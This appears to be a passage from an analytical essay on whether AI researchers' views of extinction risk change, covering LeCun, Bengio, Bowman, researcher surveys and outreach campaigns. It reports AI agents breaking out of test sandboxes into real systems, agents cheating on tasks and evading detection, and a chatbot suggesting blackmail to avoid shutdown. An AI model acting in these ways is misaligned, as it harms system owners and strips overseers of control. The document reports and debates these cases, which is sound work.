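LeCun's view of extinction hasn't changed since the Toronto debate. In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October 2026, he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline referred more narrowly to a run of incidents that summer involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

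The skeptics in the forecasting project had wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously, and these incidents supplied some. LeCun blamed the developers. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He said the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

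Bengio drew the opposite lesson in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post from September. He wrote that the agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated toward "goals nobody had specified". Both accounts could be partly right. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox to get a better score is doing what it was asked, but in a way nobody wanted, much like Russell's coffee robot.

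The incidents weaken one of LeCun's arguments from 2019, when he wrote that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would build a superintelligent machine without safeguards. Two leading companies had built safeguards for much less capable systems, and those safeguards failed. But better engineering might have worked, and the companies discovered and announced the failures, which is roughly how LeCun expects people to find and fix such problems.

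### His reasons

On 12 October, LeCun spoke at an event on industrial AI in Seoul. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking about slowing development, and he argued against it. Park (2026), in the Korean-language *LeCun calls AI rule over humanity science fiction*, reports his main reasons:

- Current AI isn't intelligent enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated.
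- Developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers.
- AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so a machine with overwhelming powers can't suddenly appear.
- With proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

His first reason is the limits of today's systems. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, Nam (2026) quotes him as saying that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can fully drive itself, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He concluded that understanding language had turned out to be easy, but understanding the real world had not.

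People who worry about extinction might answer that mathematics and software are a large exception. Much of AI research consists of that work, so a system that can't tidy a bedroom could still speed up the development of its successors. LeCun's third reason is his best reply, because gradual progress gives people time to notice problems. How much time they have depends on how fast that progress is, which was also the main point of Bengio's unanswered last comment in the 2019 thread.

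"We will have superintelligence, no doubt. But not through LLMs," LeCun told a conference near Delhi in February, according to ThePrint. LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots, so showing him a more capable chatbot won't change his mind about extinction risk. Someone would have to convince him that people couldn't control the kind of machine he expects.

He also thinks the warnings do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and said that some high school students were depressed because they believed them. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. The complaint about harm deserves an answer even from people who reject the one about motives, because sincere people can still frighten teenagers needlessly. Whether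 the fear is needless depends on the size of the risk.

### A company built on a rival idea

LeCun now has a company as well as a reputation tied to these views. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards language models as a dead end and left Meta to develop an alternative. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris and builds "world models" for industry. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

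A world model predicts how a situation will change if a machine takes a particular action. A robot about to lift a crate could predict the results of several ways of lifting it and choose one that won't drop the crate on anyone. LeCun presents this as a safety feature. He asked in Seoul how anyone can make sure that a system will act safely if it can't predict the consequences of its actions.

The same ability to predict outcomes worries people on the other side of the debate. Russell's robot disables the human only because it can predict that being switched off will stop it from fetching the coffee. A machine without foresight might do damage by accident, but it would have no reason to resist shutdown. Whether a world model makes a machine safer therefore depends on the machine's goals and how well its designers have limited them.

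LeCun already dismissed the risk of extinction in 2019, when he worked for Facebook, and he kept that view after leaving, so having a company to protect doesn't fully explain it. His commercial interests are also mixed. If he announced that agents based on language models were dangerous, he would be criticizing his competitors' product and advertising his own. Admitting that machines which plan toward goals are hard to control would work against his interests, because his company, AMI, is trying to build them. On that question, he now has investors and employees to consider as well as his public record.

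### Should AI have goals?

LeCun and Bengio argued about this on Facebook early in 2026, after an international AI summit in Delhi. In 2019, Bengio had instead mediated between LeCun and Russell.

Bengio's system at LawZero would make predictions without having goals. LeCun, by contrast, wants machines that act, and a machine needs some standard for judging results to choose between actions.

Bengio and LeCun both want a machine that understands the world well enough to predict what will happen next. Bengio would use the predictions to inform people and to check what other AI systems are about to do, while LeCun would let the machine act on them. Suppose a factory's system predicts that running a production line faster will raise output by 5% and injure a worker. Bengio's version would report both predictions, whereas LeCun's would weigh them against its objective and slow the line down if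 the objective gave enough weight to injuries.

Each design has an obvious weakness. LeCun's depends on someone having thought to include a caveat about injuries, and Mallah had objected in 2019 that there were too many such caveats to write down. Bengio's depends on people leaving the system as it is. A company could repeatedly ask a goal-free predictor which action would earn the most money and automatically carry out each answer. The combined system would then pursue a goal. Bengio's plan may therefore need rules about how people use the system, as well as the right design.

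The two men's later statements don't suggest that they came closer to agreement. LeCun repeated his position in Seoul in October, and in late November Bengio was still warning of "huge dangers", according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. As with the 2019 thread, there is no known survey of the people who read the exchange, so its effect on them is unknown.

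### Colleagues who moved without him

Some of the researchers closest to LeCun have taken up the subject without waiting for him to change his mind.

Sam Bowman, a New York University professor who studied how computers process language, belonged to the same lab as LeCun. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, he became concerned that his colleagues were underestimating their own technology. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers reacting against hype had made misleading claims about what language systems couldn't do. For example, serious researchers were still asserting that these models couldn't handle negation, though a few minutes with a recent model would have disproved this.

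The paper was also outreach. Bowman had concluded from conversations at conferences that most language researchers either didn't know the arguments about AI risk or thought those arguments were irrelevant to their own work. He began with a subject his colleagues already argued about, the accuracy of their papers. He first said that understating progress damaged the field's credibility on present-day problems, such as biased software for screening job applicants, and then that it left people unprepared for much larger effects later.

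In 2022 Bowman started the NYU Alignment Research Group with about a dozen researchers. He explained that progress had shocked him and that another decade of it might produce human-level performance on most kinds of language use, reasoning and planning. He also set out the instrumental convergence argument. According to his website, he now does technical safety research at Anthropic and is on long-term leave from NYU.

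Like Bengio, Bowman seems to have needed both the argument and the evidence. He had met people in effective altruism because he wanted to donate to charities unrelated to AI, and they introduced him to some of these ideas. He insisted that effective altruists had no special claim on the subject. LeCun, his colleague in the same laboratory, calls the movement "super toxic", but it was a useful source of ideas for Bowman.

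Bowman then tried to interest others. In February 2023, he gave an introductory talk on AI safety at Princeton, and David Rein, a researcher from his group, gave another on how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves (Princeton University's *AI Safety*). But Bowman was wary of large recruitment campaigns, and wrote in a forum comment that academics were "increasingly turned off by clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the basic arguments.

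Other colleagues stayed closer to LeCun's position. Kyunghyun Cho, also at NYU, had been a postdoctoral researcher with Bengio. In 2023, after Bengio had changed his mind, Cho publicly criticized talk of extinction as a distraction from more immediate problems. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg moved partly away from LeCun's position. In a July 2025 letter promising to build superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, but he did not mention extinction.

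These few cases can't show how common either response is. People who set up a research group or speak to reporters leave a record, while a student who quietly changes their mind about the risk doesn't. The cases also don't separate influence from selection. Bowman trained at Stanford before he came to NYU, so he was never LeCun's student. People who worry also tend to leave for places like Anthropic. If enough of them go, the researchers who remain around LeCun will look more skeptical even if he has persuaded nobody.

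Bowman's case suggests a correction to the break-even comparison. The share of followers who change their minds when the skeptic does, *f*, should leave out those who would have changed their minds anyway. If 5% of the 2,000 imaginary followers would be worried after the skeptic is persuaded, but 2% would have become worried regardless, only 3% count. The required chance of persuading the skeptic then rises from 6% to 10%.

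Bengio has since appealed directly to his own followers in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admitted that he had once minimized colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe. His request is unusually demanding, and resignations would be easier to observe than changes of opinion. But a researcher who resigned that autumn might have been reacting to the summer's incidents, or to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that the companies cared more about winning than about safety.

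### What researchers tell surveys

When Cerf asked Michael I. Jordan whether Coxon's fears were common among young researchers, Jordan replied, "Not among researchers". He attributed them to young employees of AI companies, many of whom, he said, weren't really engineers.

Surveys give a different picture, though with caveats. The largest come from AI Impacts, a project that asks published machine learning researchers about the future. In 2022, 738 people replied, 17% of those it contacted. In late 2023, it contacted researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, and 2,778 replied, about 15%. Respondents saw different versions of the question about catastrophe.

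| What respondents estimated | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 10% |

The last row describes one way the outcome in the second row could happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the people asked about it gave an estimate twice as high. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. A change of a few percentage points between surveys therefore means little unless the wording stayed the same.

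The medians didn't move between the two surveys, even though Bengio and Hinton had spoken out in that time and expected dates for human-level AI had moved closer. If thousands of researchers were following them on extinction, these figures should have reflected it. A median can hide some movement, because people tend to answer in round numbers and many could have gone from 1% to 3% without affecting it. Still, these results are discouraging for anyone who expects a famous convert to change the field's views within months.

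Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the reasons behind such estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with nine statements that Field drew from objections researchers had raised in the Gates interviews. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

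| Statement | Share agreeing | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
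| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 |

At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, since the two shares add up to 120%. A person can want engineers to think about disasters and still find the warnings exaggerated, so the 77% doesn't show that a majority fear extinction.

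Academics were almost as likely as safety researchers to expect self-preservation drives. The two groups disagreed much more about whether people could simply turn the machine off, which resembles the dispute between Russell and LeCun over the coffee robot. Most respondents agreed with LeCun about existing methods, or at least did not disagree with him.

The low response rate could have inflated these figures. If people who thought researchers should be concerned were twice as likely to answer the email, the true share would be about 63%, not 77%. The averages for safety researchers are also shaky, because they are consistent with only seven responses.

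### Unfamiliar arguments

Many respondents didn't know the arguments they were rejecting or accepting. 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better, though Field's abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 16% or so knew a little about it. The remaining 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and among academics the figure was 70%.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, because the least concerned people knew the least about the subject. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those familiar with it. If Field is right, this favours outreach to followers. LeCun knows the argument for concern well and has answered it for years, but many who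 take cues from him may never have heard it properly.

Three things count against this reading. First, the link is weaker than Field's conclusion implies. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Second, the sample included safety researchers, who know the terms because of their work and chose that work because they were worried. Third, the causation could run the other way, because people who find the idea silly have little reason to read about it.

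In a small experiment, Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rate the statements again. Three dealt with the dangers of technology, including an extract by Russell and a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not clearly more after the warnings than after the news article. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it suggests that five minutes of reading won't close a gap in familiarity, let alone change many minds. Respondents liked Russell's passage best, which fits the preference for technical authors in Gates's pilot.

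### Separating outreach from events

If a new survey found researchers twice as worried as in 2023, that would not show that outreach had contributed, because AI systems also changed enormously in those years. By the summer of 2026, agents were breaking into real companies' computers. A researcher who had never met anyone from the safety movement could have become worried by reading the news.

As with Gates's interviews, a comparison group would help. In an invented example, 20% of researchers are worried at first. Three years later, the figure is 50% among those who attended a workshop and 44% among similar researchers whom the organisers turned away at random. A before-and-after survey of the attendees would show a rise of 30 percentage points, but the workshop caused only six of those points.

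Even a real rise in worry needn't mean that anyone changed their mind, because the field keeps growing. If 20% of 1,000 established researchers are worried, and 1,000 newcomers arrive of whom 40% are worried, the overall share rises to 30% even though nobody's view has changed. Ruling this out would require surveying the same people again.

Growth in the number of alignment papers is also poor evidence that outreach persuaded anyone. Krueger thinks the field eventually became interested in alignment mainly because alignment methods made language models more useful, and that worry about extinction had little to do with it. A company that wants its chatbot to follow instructions will pay for some of the same research as a foundation that wants to prevent a catastrophe. The growth does make the subject easier for students to enter.

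### A third target

Some people who used to address researchers now address the general public. After more than a decade of arguing with colleagues, Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to inform and organize ordinary people. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, decided that there was now plenty of research on how AI might evade control but too few people explaining it.

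The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a change of strategy. For about ten years, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to get elite institutions to take the risk from AI seriously. Now some safety groups pay people with large online audiences. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced video makers, including one who used to post about romance novels. It required that 60% of their output during the fellowship be about AI's effects on society.

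These efforts reach people. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but one paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored on the science series SciShow got 1.8 million. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat, has had 5.8 million views.

But view counts don't measure how many people changed their minds. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, took ControlAI's money for the episode and told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". If he could make the video without being persuaded, viewers can presumably watch it without being persuaded too. Some of the sponsored videos don't mention extinction and instead cover subjects such as how quickly AI is improving. Those might still prepare viewers for the argument, as Russell's book may have prepared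 Bengio, but view counts wouldn't show that either.

Alarming titles can also attract more views. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Researchers in Gates's pilot had complained about this emphasis on fear. A title that attracts the public may therefore make a machine learning student less willing to listen, and give LeCun another example of the harm he says the warnings do.

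Public campaigns have also made the subject more partisan. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of obstructing American progress. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit focused on AI fairness and accountability, told the newspaper that money on both sides had polarized the field and drawn attention away from civil rights. But political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders have endorsed the same declaration on keeping people in charge of AI. Not all such allies believe that AI could cause human extinction, and a campaign for regulation may not need them to.

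Voters can press governments to restrict AI companies in a way that researchers can't, whatever LeCun or his students think. Outreach with this aim is best measured by laws and votes. If the aim is to get more people working on alignment, a video with a million viewers may reach only a handful who could do the research.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work. A year of that spending would pay for 1,200 conversations with researchers, at Arkose's estimate of $1,000 a call. Nobody can say which is the better use of the money until someone follows up with the viewers, as Gates did with her interviewees. The institute could pay to show a video in randomly chosen cities, then survey people there and in other cities a few months later about what they believe and whether they have acted on it.
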